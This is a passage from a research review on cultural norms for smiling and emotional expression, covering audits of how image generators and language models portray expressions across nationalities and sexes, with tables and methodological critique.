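Russia is the standard example of a country where people smile less, and Gurfinkel relied on it, citing a small survey. According to Nautilus' *What a Russian Smile Means*, Maria Arapova of Lomonosov Moscow State University conducted the survey in 2006 as part of her doctoral research. She asked 130 university students from Russia, the United States and other countries what they would do if they met a stranger's eye. That leaves only a few dozen students per country, and they reported what they would do, not what they had done.

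In a later article, Arapova (2016) suggests that Russian smiling differs because of the country's history, restrictions in Orthodox Christianity, and Russian traditions of laughter. The questionnaire could not test these interpretations.

Larger samples support part of the claim. The psychologist Kennon Sheldon told PsyPost that he and Russian colleagues had compared hundreds of Russian students with hundreds of Americans and found that the Russians were no less happy but were more reluctant to show it, perhaps especially to strangers.

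If the Russian rule is mainly about strangers, it fits with the webcam recordings, in which 14,079 Russians smiled about as much as the average nationality. An amusing ad gives viewers a reason to smile, with no stranger to smile at. An image model would be wrong to draw Russians as solemn even when something is funny, and probably also wrong to draw them beaming at passers-by.

### What faces have in common

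Despite these national differences, people around the world make many of the same facial expressions in similar situations. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries, and to record the situations in which each occurred, such as weddings and sporting events. The links between expressions and situations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) explains that the software had to follow a face over time, because an expression that looks like anger at one instant may turn out to be awe or confusion.

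This result is compatible with large differences between countries in how much people smile. People in both Jakarta and Chicago may smile more at weddings than in queues, even if the Americans smile more than the Indonesians in both settings. Cowen's team measured which expressions go with which occasions, and a display rule can change how strongly or how often people show an expression without changing the occasions for it.

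Whether a face reveals what a person feels is a separate dispute. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they argued that the connection is too weak for an observer to infer an emotion from a face, because angry people often don't scowl and people who scowl are often not angry. The videos from 144 countries don't refute this, since nobody asked the people in them how they felt. Someone smiling at a wedding may be happy, or may be smiling because guests are expected to.

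*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined 45,231 facial reactions to short videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, and asked participants to describe their own feelings. The researchers found 21 distinct dimensions in these descriptions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements differed in intensity in Japan but accompanied similar feelings, much as Ekman and Friesen's original theory of display rules would predict. The researchers also report "massive individual differences in experience", and a pattern that holds across thousands of people may reveal little about one person's expression.

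Niedenthal and colleagues consider it no longer defensible to claim that emotional expressions are completely universal or completely culturally constructed. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* goes further and argues that research should stop treating universality as its main subject. Its participants differed strikingly in how expressive their faces were, and each person's expressiveness was consistent across situations and partners. Physical measurements, such as whether the lips are parted, are therefore the safest for generated pictures. A label such as "happy" adds an assumption about feeling that Barrett's side would reject even for a photograph of a real person.

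### Posed pictures and everyday faces

The table lists data on recorded smiles from Girard and McDuff, legislators' portraits from Tsai and colleagues, and ratings from Krys and colleagues. A dash means the study did not include that country. The last two columns give Cohen's d, where a negative number means that smiling lowered the rating.

| Country | Time smiling at an ad | Legislators smiling | Legislators with excited smiles | Effect on apparent intelligence | Effect on apparent honesty |
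|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.5% | 97% | 26% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Egypt | 10.9% | – | – | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| United Kingdom | 9.3% | 83% | 21% | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Russia | 6.5% | – | – | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| South Korea | 4.5% | 89% | 20% | −0.36 | 0.52 |
| Mexico | 4.2% | 66% | 8% | −0.09 | 0.35 |
| China | 3.4% | 45% | 3% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Japan | 2.8% | 76% | 12% | −0.41 | 0.47 |
| Indonesia | 1.7% | – | – | 0.09 | 0.00 |
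| Germany | – | 93% | 21% | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| France | – | 90% | 16% | −0.16 | 0.23 |

The difference between norms for posed pictures and everyday behavior is clearest in South Korea. Almost nine in ten of its legislators smile in their portraits, although South Koreans smiled little at ads and students there rated smiling strangers as less intelligent. Japan is similar. The first two columns measure different things, a share of time and a share of people, but the order of the countries also differs between them. South Koreans smiled at ads for about half as long as Britons, yet a larger share of South Korean legislators than British ones smile in their portraits.

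The portraits people choose for themselves also vary by country, so there is no single worldwide norm for photographs. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Americans smiled more intensely on their Facebook pages than Taiwanese people did, and Niedenthal and colleagues cite a study in which smiles were far more common in the social media of Western Europeans than of Eastern Europeans. Still, people almost everywhere put on an expression for the camera, and the legislators' portraits suggest that a smile has become the usual one in many countries where people are more reserved in daily life.

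Most published pictures of people were probably posed, selected or paid for. Few people upload photographs of themselves watching television with a blank face. An image model trained on such material could learn the expressions people wear in portraits and apply them to every scene, even if it had no preference for American faces. A smile is probably accurate in an official portrait of a Korean politician, but the same smile on Korean commuters on a train may be carried over from posed portraits.

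## Audits of faces made by image models

An audit is a systematic test of a model's outputs against a stated standard. Most audits of generated faces check sex, race and age, and only a few look at expression. Lan, An and colleagues came closest to testing Gurfinkel's complaint in *Imagining the Far East* (2025), because they asked people in East Asia what looked wrong to them.

### Complaints about a "big smile"

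The team recruited 20 Chinese, nine Korean and seven Japanese users. Each used DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 for the task of "drawing an attractive East Asian woman". The participants wrote their prompts in English and made 675 pictures in total. They then went through their pictures one at a time with an interviewer and explained any bias they saw.

Lan and colleagues sorted the complaints into 18 types. The largest group, with 144 reports, was Westernization, meaning features and styling that looked Western to participants. Fourteen of those reports concerned a big smile that shows the teeth. One Chinese participant said that Stable Diffusion "always produces a very exaggerated big smile" and that showing so many teeth was neither common nor ideal for East Asian women. Another thought a DALL·E face had the smile of a confident, sunny American-born Chinese woman.

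The study shows that some East Asian users notice wide smiles in generated pictures and see them as foreign, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the models draw such smiles. Participants complained of wide smiles 14 times across 675 pictures, or about once per 48, and nobody counted the smiles that drew no complaint. The smile was also the least common of the seven complaints about Westernization, well behind makeup (27 reports) and bony or sharp faces (24). Participants also reported nine harsh gazes and nine dull ones, so they objected slightly more often to a severe or lifeless look than to a wide smile.

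The task may have affected the result. Asking for an "attractive" woman probably makes a model's images more like fashion and advertising pictures, and the participants judged the images against their own ideal of beauty, which they often described as soft or gentle. They were also young (23 on average) and university-educated. The study had no comparison set of Western women, so it can't show whether the models gave East Asian women the same smile as everyone else.

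"East Asian" also covers several norms. *Do They All Look the Same?* (2016), an analysis of Twitter profile pictures from China, Japan and South Korea, found that the Japanese smiled most and the Chinese least. Lan and colleagues quote two participants on the smile, both Chinese, and the published counts don't separate the three nationalities. Japanese users might not find the same smile exaggerated.

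### How often generated people smile

*The Digital Mirror* reports smile rates, though not by nationality. In March and April 2024, the study asked two image tools, Ideogram and DALL·E 3, for pictures of people in particular jobs, such as a speech therapist. The prompts named only the job, which avoids the problem with the selfies in Gurfinkel's essay, whose prompt told everyone to smile, as Downes pointed out in *AI and the American Smile*. The study then classed each face as smiling with teeth, smiling without teeth, neutral, focused or serious.

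The rates for women (72.9%) and men (29.5%) are so far apart that the overall rate depends heavily on how many of each the tools drew. Women made up 192 of the 602 people, or 31.9%, which gives:

0.319 × 72.9% + 0.681 × 29.5% ≈ 43%

Fewer than half of these people smiled, and only about a quarter showed their teeth. Half of the men drawn by DALL·E 3 looked focused on their work. These results are evidence against the idea that image models always produce smiles, at least when the prompt describes someone at work.

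The same arithmetic explains most of the difference between the two tools.

| Tool | Women smiling | Men smiling | Women as a share of people drawn | Everyone smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 74.5% | 33.3% | 52.6% | 55.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 66.7% | 27.6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 72.9% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 43.4% |

Ideogram's overall smile rate is 22.5 points higher than DALL·E 3's. If DALL·E 3 had drawn as many women as Ideogram did but kept its own smile rates for each sex, its overall rate would have been about 48%. Roughly 16 of the 22.5 points therefore come from the difference in how many women the models drew. Similarly, if a model drew mostly women for "a Thai person" and mostly men for "a German person", the Thai pictures would contain more smiles even if nationality had no effect on expression.

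Expressions also vary with occupation. In jobs where most workers are women, the share of men who smiled rose from 33% to 50% in Ideogram's pictures and from 28% to 40% in DALL·E 3's. Many of these jobs involve caring for or serving people, so the models may have learned the expressions that go with the work. An audit that requested nurses in one country and engineers in another could not separate the effect of country from that of occupation.

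How often people smile in plain portraits varies widely between image models. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) used prompts such as "color portrait photograph of a person" with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They made 1,344 pictures in two rounds, four weeks apart, in March and April 2025. They had planned to record only whether each person smiled, but this was useless for two of the three tools, because everyone in the DALL·E pictures smiled and almost no one in the Midjourney pictures did. They measured the curve of the lips instead, and found that women had more intense smiles than men.

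DALL·E 3 showed a third of the workers smiling in one audit and every person smiling in the other. The word "portrait" probably explains much of the difference, since people pose for portraits. But the audits were also a year apart, and one team used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT and the other through Microsoft's Bing, so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Describing a model's default expression makes little sense without saying what kind of picture the user requested.

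American norms alone also don't easily explain the contrast with Midjourney, because American companies make both tools, yet their plain portraits fall at opposite extremes. If both companies trained on collections full of smiling Americans, something else must have removed the smiles from Midjourney's portraits, perhaps a preference for moody, artistic photographs.

### Earlier audits and the advertising baseline

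Earlier audits found the same difference between women and men in models that have since been replaced. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) generated about 8,000 portraits for 1,016 occupations with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, and scored the faces with Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. In all three tools, women smiled more and looked happier, while men more often looked neutral or angry. Another audit, summarized in *The Digital Mirror*, covered more than 15,000 pictures from DALL·E 2 and also found more smiling women, in occupations where women predominate.

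Women also smile more than men in real photographs, including the American yearbooks that Ginosar and colleagues studied, so these results don't show that the models exaggerate the difference. Testing for exaggeration requires comparing the size of the difference in generated and real pictures. Zhou and colleagues collected suitable pictures for this, 10,160 from Google Images with the same job titles. They report using them as a benchmark for sex and race, but not for smiles.

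Advertising is another possible benchmark. *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media* (2019) used Face++ to score smiles from 0 to 100 in brands' pictures. Women averaged 55.6 and men 42.8. Most faces had either no smile or a full one, so few scored near those averages. Women more often had a full smile than none, except for Asian women. A model that copied such advertisements closely would therefore draw full smiles on Asian women less often than on other women, which is the opposite of what participants in the study by Lan and colleagues complained about.

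### What the word "happy" changes

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* is the largest of these audits. It uses software to estimate the sex, race and age of the people shown when a prompt names an emotion, rather than counting smiles. Each of the eight models tested made 1,000 portraits with no emotion named and 1,000 for each of the six emotions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the eight models.

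| Emotion in the prompt | Men | White | Black | Asian | Aged 20–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 80.3% |
| Happy | 57.7% | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 86.4% |
| Sad | 73.9% | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 77.0% |
| Angry | 95.4% | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 40.4% |

Prompts for a happy person produced almost exactly the same share of men as prompts that named no emotion, although the paper's title suggests they would produce more women. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) also found a rough balance between the sexes when an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was prompted for people with positive emotions. Happy faces were somewhat younger than faces from prompts that named no emotion, and more of them were Black. The phrase "grumpy old men" is closer to the data, since nearly all the angry faces were male and more than half looked between 40 and 59.

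Compared with the baseline, which specified no emotion, the share of Asian faces fell for every emotion tested, including happiness. The averages depend too heavily on one model to show that this reflects the stereotype of the inexpressive Asian. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, made about 90% of its baseline faces Asian and produced roughly 900 of the 2,102 Asian faces in the baseline, so a large change in its output moves the average for all eight models.

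The researchers scored the 8,000 baseline faces only for sex, race, age and attractiveness, though the set would also be good for counting default smiles. They say they did not test whether the faces would pass as happy or angry in different cultures, and the prompts didn't name any nationality.

Even so, differences in the share of women among the baseline faces can distort comparisons of smiles across models or languages. Women made up 95% of the baseline faces from one Western model, SANA, and 3% from another, Proteus. In Kolors, a Chinese model, the share was 46% with an English prompt and 0.3% with its Chinese translation. Suppose Kolors drew smiles at the rates in *The Digital Mirror*, 72.9% for women and 29.5% for men. Translating the prompt would then cut the overall smile rate from about 50% to 30%, without changing how often either sex smiled. A researcher who didn't check the sex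 of the faces might wrongly conclude that the model had adapted to Chinese reserve.

A prompt for a happy person can change more than the mouth. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named a race, a sex and usually a quality such as "happy" or "unhappy". In the older version, 2.1, unhappy people mostly had exaggerated frowns and turned-down mouths. In the newer version, 3.5, they also looked older and less groomed, and the women wore no makeup. Happy people looked young, sleek and polished. These descriptions are mostly the researchers' own reading of the pictures, although software also estimated younger ages for faces prompted with positive qualities.

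They also tested the link with beauty numerically. Software converted each face into a vector, with similar faces close together. For each race and sex, the researchers took the average distance from the happy faces to faces prompted as "unattractive" and subtracted the average distance to faces prompted as "attractive". They did the same for unhappy faces. A positive result means the faces are closer to the attractive ones. The result was positive for happy faces in every group and negative for unhappy ones.

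This link could have affected the study by Lan and colleagues. If a model associates "attractive" with "happy", adding "attractive" to a prompt for a woman may produce a happier face. Stable Diffusion 3, one of the three models in that study, is closely related to the version that Doh and colleagues tested. Some of the 14 big smiles may therefore have come from the word "attractive" and not from how the model represents East Asian women. Repeating the task without that word would test this.

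The conflation also makes users' reactions harder to interpret. Someone who dislikes a "happy" portrait may be objecting to the smile, the heavy makeup or the flawless skin. In the East Asian study, makeup drew about twice as many complaints as the smile.

### The missing comparison with local photographs

A direct test of Gurfinkel's claim would count smiles in generated pictures of people of several nationalities and compare the counts with those from real photographs from the same countries. No published audit appears to have done this. *Back to the Communities* reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and listed the features they used to measure it. Ten studies looked at food, and only two looked at "emotions/values".

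Some audits compare nationalities but score things other than emotional expression. *Culture in Action* (2025) tested how faithfully models draw social activities in 16 countries. The models did better on richer countries and worst on culturally specific activities such as celebrations. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) comes closer to testing for an American default. It converted pictures from five models into vectors, grouped similar pictures and compared how each country's pictures were spread over the groups. Prompts that named no country gave almost the same pictures as prompts that named the United States.

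That is good evidence that the models' default scenes look American. It doesn't show that the people in them have American expressions, because clothes, buildings and skin color also affect how similar two pictures are. The people in these scenes could still smile more than Americans do.

*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for the public, suggests that a smile can be a clue that a picture is fake. Its section on violations of cultural norms includes a picture of Russians, with the advice that Russians don't typically smile at strangers in photographs. This may be a useful rule of thumb, but its value depends on how often real Russians smile in comparable photographs, which an audit would have to establish.

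A hypothetical example shows why the real photographs are essential. Suppose researchers collect ordinary portraits of Americans and Japanese people and find smiles in 75% of the American portraits and 45% of the Japanese ones. They then ask three models for portraits of each nationality.

| Invented smile rates | United States | Japan | Gap between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real local portraits | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
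| Model A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model C | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

Model A's smile rate is close to the real rate for Americans but 33 percentage points too high for Japanese people. An American default would produce this pattern, because it would apply a fairly accurate American rate to everyone else. Model B's rate is 15 points too high for both groups, so it preserves the difference between them. Its error is a general excess of smiles, which misrepresents Americans as much as Japanese people.

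The test needs real and generated pictures from at least two countries. Without the real photographs, a researcher would see that Model A generates smiles at nearly the same rate for both countries, and might praise it for treating them equally. A researcher who had photographs only from Japan would find too many smiles in both models' pictures, but couldn't tell whether the models were defaulting to American norms or generating too many smiles for every country.

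An audit also needs enough images. With 200 generated pictures and 200 photographs per country, chance could easily produce a five-point difference like Model A's in the United States, but not the 33-point difference in Japan.

Model C resembles a service persona, since nearly everyone smiles and the rate is well above the real American one. But this result is hard to interpret because no rate can exceed 100%. The invented photographs show three smiling Americans for every unsmiling one, and about 0.8 smiling Japanese people for every unsmiling one. If a model multiplied both ratios by 40, the smile rates would become 99% and 97%. The gap would nearly vanish even though the model had raised both ratios by the same factor, because both rates would be close to 100%. Model A instead raises the ratios unequally, by a factor of 1.3 for Americans and 4.3 for Japanese people.

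Every DALL·E 3 portrait in the audit by Weinmann and colleagues had a smile. If prompts that name a nationality also produced only smiling portraits, counting smiles would not show whether the model portrays nationalities differently. Researchers would have to measure how wide the smiles are, as the audit did for women and men.

The photographs must also match the generated pictures. For South Korea, official portraits and recordings of people watching advertisements would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. It is sensible to use the kind of picture that the prompt requests, with the same mix of sexes and ages. Profile pictures are a reasonable match for a prompt that asks for a casual portrait.

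Newer image models need such a test even more. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 that were available in late January 2026. He made 3,200 pictures with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white. Gemini drew more women and GPT Image more men. The audit measured only sex and skin tone, and the audits that do score smiles used older models, so none of them can show what expressions the commercial models of late 2026 give people. Because Gemini drew more women, a simple count would probably find more smiles in its pictures, even if the two models drew each sex smiling at the same rate.

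### Errors in the scoring software

An audit covering many countries would need thousands of pictures, which researchers usually score with software. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, the scores can show differences between groups that aren't in the pictures, or hide ones that are.

Doh and colleagues tested their generated faces with three programs that classify people as women or men. Two of the programs, InsightFace and DeepFace, often misclassified unhappy women as men. On faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, InsightFace correctly classified 84.8% of happy women but only 28.5% of unhappy ones. With DeepFace, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. The third program, FairFace, correctly classified more than 91% of the unhappy women. The problem was worst for Black women. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, InsightFace correctly classified 1% of the unhappy Black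 women.

Such errors would exaggerate the difference in how often women and men smile. In a hypothetical set of generated images, 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men smile. A program classifies every man correctly but recognizes only 84.8% of the smiling women and 28.5% of the unsmiling ones as women, the rates InsightFace achieved for happy and unhappy women. It would count most of the unsmiling women as men. The researcher would then report that 75% of women and 26% of men smiled, a gap of 49 percentage points instead of the true 20.

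Real audits are unlikely to make errors that large, because the "unhappy" faces were caricatures and ordinary unsmiling women are probably easier to classify. *The Digital Mirror* did not rely on software to classify faces. Weinmann and colleagues coded sex by hand, and two coders who both checked a fifth of the pictures agreed on all of them. This error therefore did not cause the difference between women and men in those two audits. It is more likely to affect the results of Zhou and colleagues, who used Face++ to classify both sex and smiles, although Doh and colleagues did not test that program.

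*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used FairFace and checked it on generated faces whose sex the prompt had specified. FairFace correctly identified at least 97% of each sex under all six emotions. The audit's software for rating attractiveness made errors on 22.7% of women's faces and 9.3% of men's, so good performance on one facial feature does not guarantee good performance on another.

Errors in detecting the smile itself would matter most in a comparison of countries. Suppose a program detects 95% of smiles on American faces but only 80% on Japanese ones, perhaps because its developers trained it mostly on Americans. Suppose it also reports a smile on 5% of unsmiling faces in both countries. The imaginary Model A has true smile rates of 80% for the United States and 78% for Japan, but the program would report 77% and 64%. A model that ignores nationality would then look as if it had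 partly adapted to Japan.

Real photographs also help with this problem. If the researcher ran the same program on the real Japanese portraits, it would report smiles in 39% of them instead of 45%. The excess of smiles for Japan would then appear to be about 25 points instead of 33, which is an underestimate but still leads to the right conclusion. This works only if the program makes the same errors on generated faces as on real ones, which researchers would need to check by having people code a sample of each.

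Ginosar and colleagues measured smiles by the curve of the lips, which avoids any judgment about whether a person is happy. They validated the measure on portraits of American high school students, so coders should confirm that the same number corresponds to the same smile on Japanese, Nigerian and Russian faces before anyone uses it to compare countries.

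## Language models tested on emotion across cultures

Because language models have no facial expressions to measure, researchers mostly test them with questions that people in several countries have also answered. Some questions are about which emotions a person would show, and others are about what someone in a story or picture feels.

### Multilingual but not multicultural

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that can write Japanese also follows Japanese norms about emotion. They concluded that the models of 2023 did not, and later studies often start from this finding.

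Havaldar and colleagues measured the distances between vectors for phrases with 271 emotion words, such as "I feel joy", first in models trained on one language each and then in XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on many. Distances in the English-only model were almost uncorrelated with those in the Japanese-only model (0.06 on average), but within XLM-RoBERTa the English and Japanese distances correlated at 0.49. The English distances in XLM-RoBERTa were similar to those in the English-only model (a correlation of 0.76), while the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese distances matched their own single-language models less closely (0.32 to 0.38). Training on many languages at once seems to have made the arrangement of emotions in the other languages more like the English one.

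Some of these differences may come from the models' training data. Machine translation also erased distinctions before the test began, turning the 271 English words into 210 different Chinese words.

The researchers then tested the text that models write. They gave GPT-3 sentences such as "I received an award in front of my coworkers" and checked whether "I feel proud" was a more likely continuation in English, and "I feel ashamed" in Japanese. They found no consistent pattern across six scenarios. This suggests that GPT-3 did not reproduce the cultural difference, but it does not suggest that GPT-3 defaulted to American norms.

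Havaldar and colleagues also put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. They either wrote the question in English and added a sentence such as "You live in Japan," or translated it and named no country. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated from 1 to 7 how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker. English answers were rated highest. For Chinese and Japanese, answers were rated lower when the question was translated than when it was in English and named the country. The researchers compared GPT-4 in Japanese to an American who is fluent in the language but doesn't know the culture.

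The evidence doesn't fully support this comparison. The volunteers gave a single score for both wording and content, so stilted Japanese could have lowered it. Nobody checked whether the Japanese answers resembled what Americans say. The paper's main example may also reflect a translation problem. In English, GPT-4 wrote that it would feel nervous about confronting a friend at home, but in Japanese it called the idea fun and exciting. The Japanese question used *taiketsu*, a word that also fits a showdown in a game, so GPT-4 may have been describing a friendly contest.

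Since then, researchers have increasingly replaced a few volunteers' impressions with survey data. In 2024, Shiran Dudy and colleagues tested models on how Americans and Japanese people express mixed emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as earlier evidence that models only partly match people. Dudy also co-wrote the 2026 study, as did Cristina Salvador, the psychologist whose survey provides its human data.

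### An American who is warmer than Americans

Salvador and colleagues surveyed 598 adults (198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans). The participants imagined discussing four events with friends and family: doing well on an exam, doing badly on one, hearing good news about people close to them, and hearing bad news about them. For each event, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions.

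Eight of these emotions were social. Four were engaging emotions, which tie a person to others (closeness, friendly feelings, guilt and shame), and four were disengaging emotions, which assert the separate self (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration). The table of emotions in the paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which contradicts both the paper's own definitions and *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples*. This is probably a typing error that did not affect the analysis, because the team reproduced all of Salvador's findings from the human data.

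Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. European Americans did the reverse overall, but both groups expressed friendliness and closeness more strongly than pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration more strongly than guilt and shame. The gap between the positive emotions was larger among Latin Americans, and the gap between the negative ones was larger among European Americans. Latin Americans were also more expressive overall. They were about 12 years younger on average, but Salvador's team found no systematic effect of age.

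Other cultures that emphasize ties to the group don't necessarily share the Latin American pattern. The University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023) describes a second study by Salvador's team, with about 550 people from Colombia, the United States and Japan. The Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less, and guilt and shame more, than the other two groups. A model would therefore be wrong to give a Japanese persona the same warmth as a Mexican one.

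Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the first survey to six models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. The main text gives the OpenAI model as GPT-4o-mini and the appendix as o4-mini, which is a different product. Each prompt told the model to imagine that it could feel emotions like a human and to answer as, for example, a white American born and living in the United States. Prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas were in Spanish. The team repeated each prompt 190 times, which gives:

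4 situations × 12 emotions × 3 personas × 6 models × 190 repetitions = 164,160 answers

Every model expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, regardless of persona. This matched the pattern among Latin Americans but not European Americans. All the models except Qwen even gave the American persona stronger engaging emotions than the Latin American personas. Among engaging emotions, they favored pleasant ones, such as closeness and friendliness, over guilt and shame by a wider margin than people did.

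This is evidence against the idea that models simply default to American norms. European Americans are well represented in training data, yet the models portray them as warmer than the survey respondents were, and closer to a service persona. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be responsible because it rewards friendliness toward users, but they did not test this.

The study also used a different format, with all prompts in English. The model was given one engaging and one disengaging emotion and had to choose which it would express more strongly. In a separate task without a persona, it chose whether an American or a Latin American would express an emotion more strongly.

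| Model | Engaging emotion chosen, Latin American personas | Engaging emotion chosen, American persona | Latin American chosen as more expressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 60.7% | 54.8% | 73.6% |
| Gemini | 58.7% | 45.4% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek | 69.6% | 54.4% | 81.6% |
| Phi | 63.0% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| Mistral | 63.0% | 57.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen | 96.7% | 69.0% | 2.4% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasize that five of the six models still chose engaging emotions more than half the time for the American persona. But five of the six also chose them more often for Latin Americans than for Americans, which is the correct direction. These models seem to combine a roughly correct cultural difference with a general lean toward engaging emotions. This is the same kind of error as in the invented example of an image model that showed people smiling too much in every country but preserved the gap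 between countries. Nobody gave people the forced-choice task, so the size of the lean is unknown.

### Why the answers hardly vary

The models' answers were also much less varied than people's. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated an effective number of rating categories:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at each of the six points on the scale. If the answers are spread evenly over all six points, N is 6. If 90% are a 5 and the rest are a 4, N is about 1.4. For people, the average N was 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile. For the models, it was 2.79, 3.30 and 3.23, respectively. After a personal failure, every model playing the American gave each positive emotion the same rating in all 190 repetitions.

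The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 198 Americans had different temperaments, while the model received the same short description 190 times. A single person who took the survey 190 times might also give similar answers. The result is a good reason not to substitute a repeated persona prompt for a survey sample, but it doesn't show that a model would answer identically for a shy American and an outgoing one.

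The repetition also inflates statistical significance, because the tests treat 190 nearly identical answers as if they came from 190 people. Even a tiny difference between personas can look certain, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their significance.

The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with human ratings (0.47). This was true of models from American, Chinese and French companies, and the researchers found no meaningful difference by country of origin.

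### Temperature and language

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Raising it might produce more varied answers that match people's better. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each model +1 for each human finding it reproduced, −1 for each significant result in the opposite direction and 0 where there was no significant difference.

The text refers to nine findings, but the results table has only eight rows. Phi's rows add up to 0, not the printed 2, and Qwen's add up to 3, not the printed 4. A missing ninth row can't explain both differences, because it could add at most 1 to Phi's total. The scores below are sums of the eight rows, so the maximum is 8.

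| Model | Original test | Higher temperature | English prompts for all personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Mistral | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A higher temperature did not reliably help, and for most models it barely changed the spread of answers. The exception was Qwen. When it played the American, its effective number of categories rose by 3.4, to around the human level, but its score fell from 3 to 0, since more varied answers can still be wrong on average. GPT's score fell from 3 to 2, but this may only be the difference between two runs because, according to the appendix, the model's temperature could not be changed.

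English prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas raised every model's score. In English, most models did better at reproducing Latin Americans' larger gap between friendliness and pride, and three did better at reproducing their greater overall expressiveness. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge of Latin America is easier to access in English.

A simpler possibility is that the model uses the six-point scale differently in Spanish and English. The original test compared answers across the two languages, so this difference would look cultural. Using English for every persona removes this problem. The Spanish prompts also switched between the familiar and formal words for "you", which may have added to the problem. The change to English could not correct the American persona's excess of engaging emotions, because its prompts were already in English.

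### Working out what other people feel

Other tests measure how well models identify emotions. Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 questions for *CULEMO*, such as how you would feel if someone wore black to a wedding. At least five native speakers from each of six countries chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral for each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. They tested models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When an English prompt named the country, GPT-4 matched the majority on 64% of questions for Mexico, 60% for the United States and 40% for India.

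German annotators chose "neutral" for 87% of the questions, so always answering "neutral" would have scored 87%. The best model, Ministral 8B, scored 72%, and GPT-4 scored about 50%. The larger models apparently attributed feelings to Germans where the annotators reported none.

The German answers are hard to believe, which weakens this apparently strong evidence that models exaggerate emotion for a reserved culture. Most annotators in the other five countries said they would feel joy on getting into medical school, while most German annotators said "neutral". It seems more likely that the German annotators used the categories differently, or answered carelessly, than that Germans are indifferent to such news. Germany's scores may therefore reflect the annotation more than German norms.

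Belay and colleagues conclude that English prompts naming the country often work better than prompts in the local language. GPT-4 scored 54% for Ethiopia in English and 29% in Amharic, but for Germany, India and Mexico its scores in the two languages differed by no more than one percentage point. Gemini 1.5 Flash did at least as well in the local language as in English for all five countries whose local language was not English. Havaldar and colleagues' finding that models do worse in a user's own language therefore did not hold for every model by 2025, at least on this task.

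Adding the country's name to an English prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 0 to 6 points. The paper also reports a 21-point gain for GPT-4 when a Hindi prompt named India, but its tables show accuracy of 41% without the name and 40% with it.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers*, built a harder test from situations that should arouse different emotions in different cultures. One story contains white lanterns, which suggest mourning in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive elsewhere. GPT-4.5 wrote the stories, then GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the emotion in seven languages. The researchers dropped stories with the same predicted emotion in every language. Native speakers then chose the correct answers from a list of 14 emotions.

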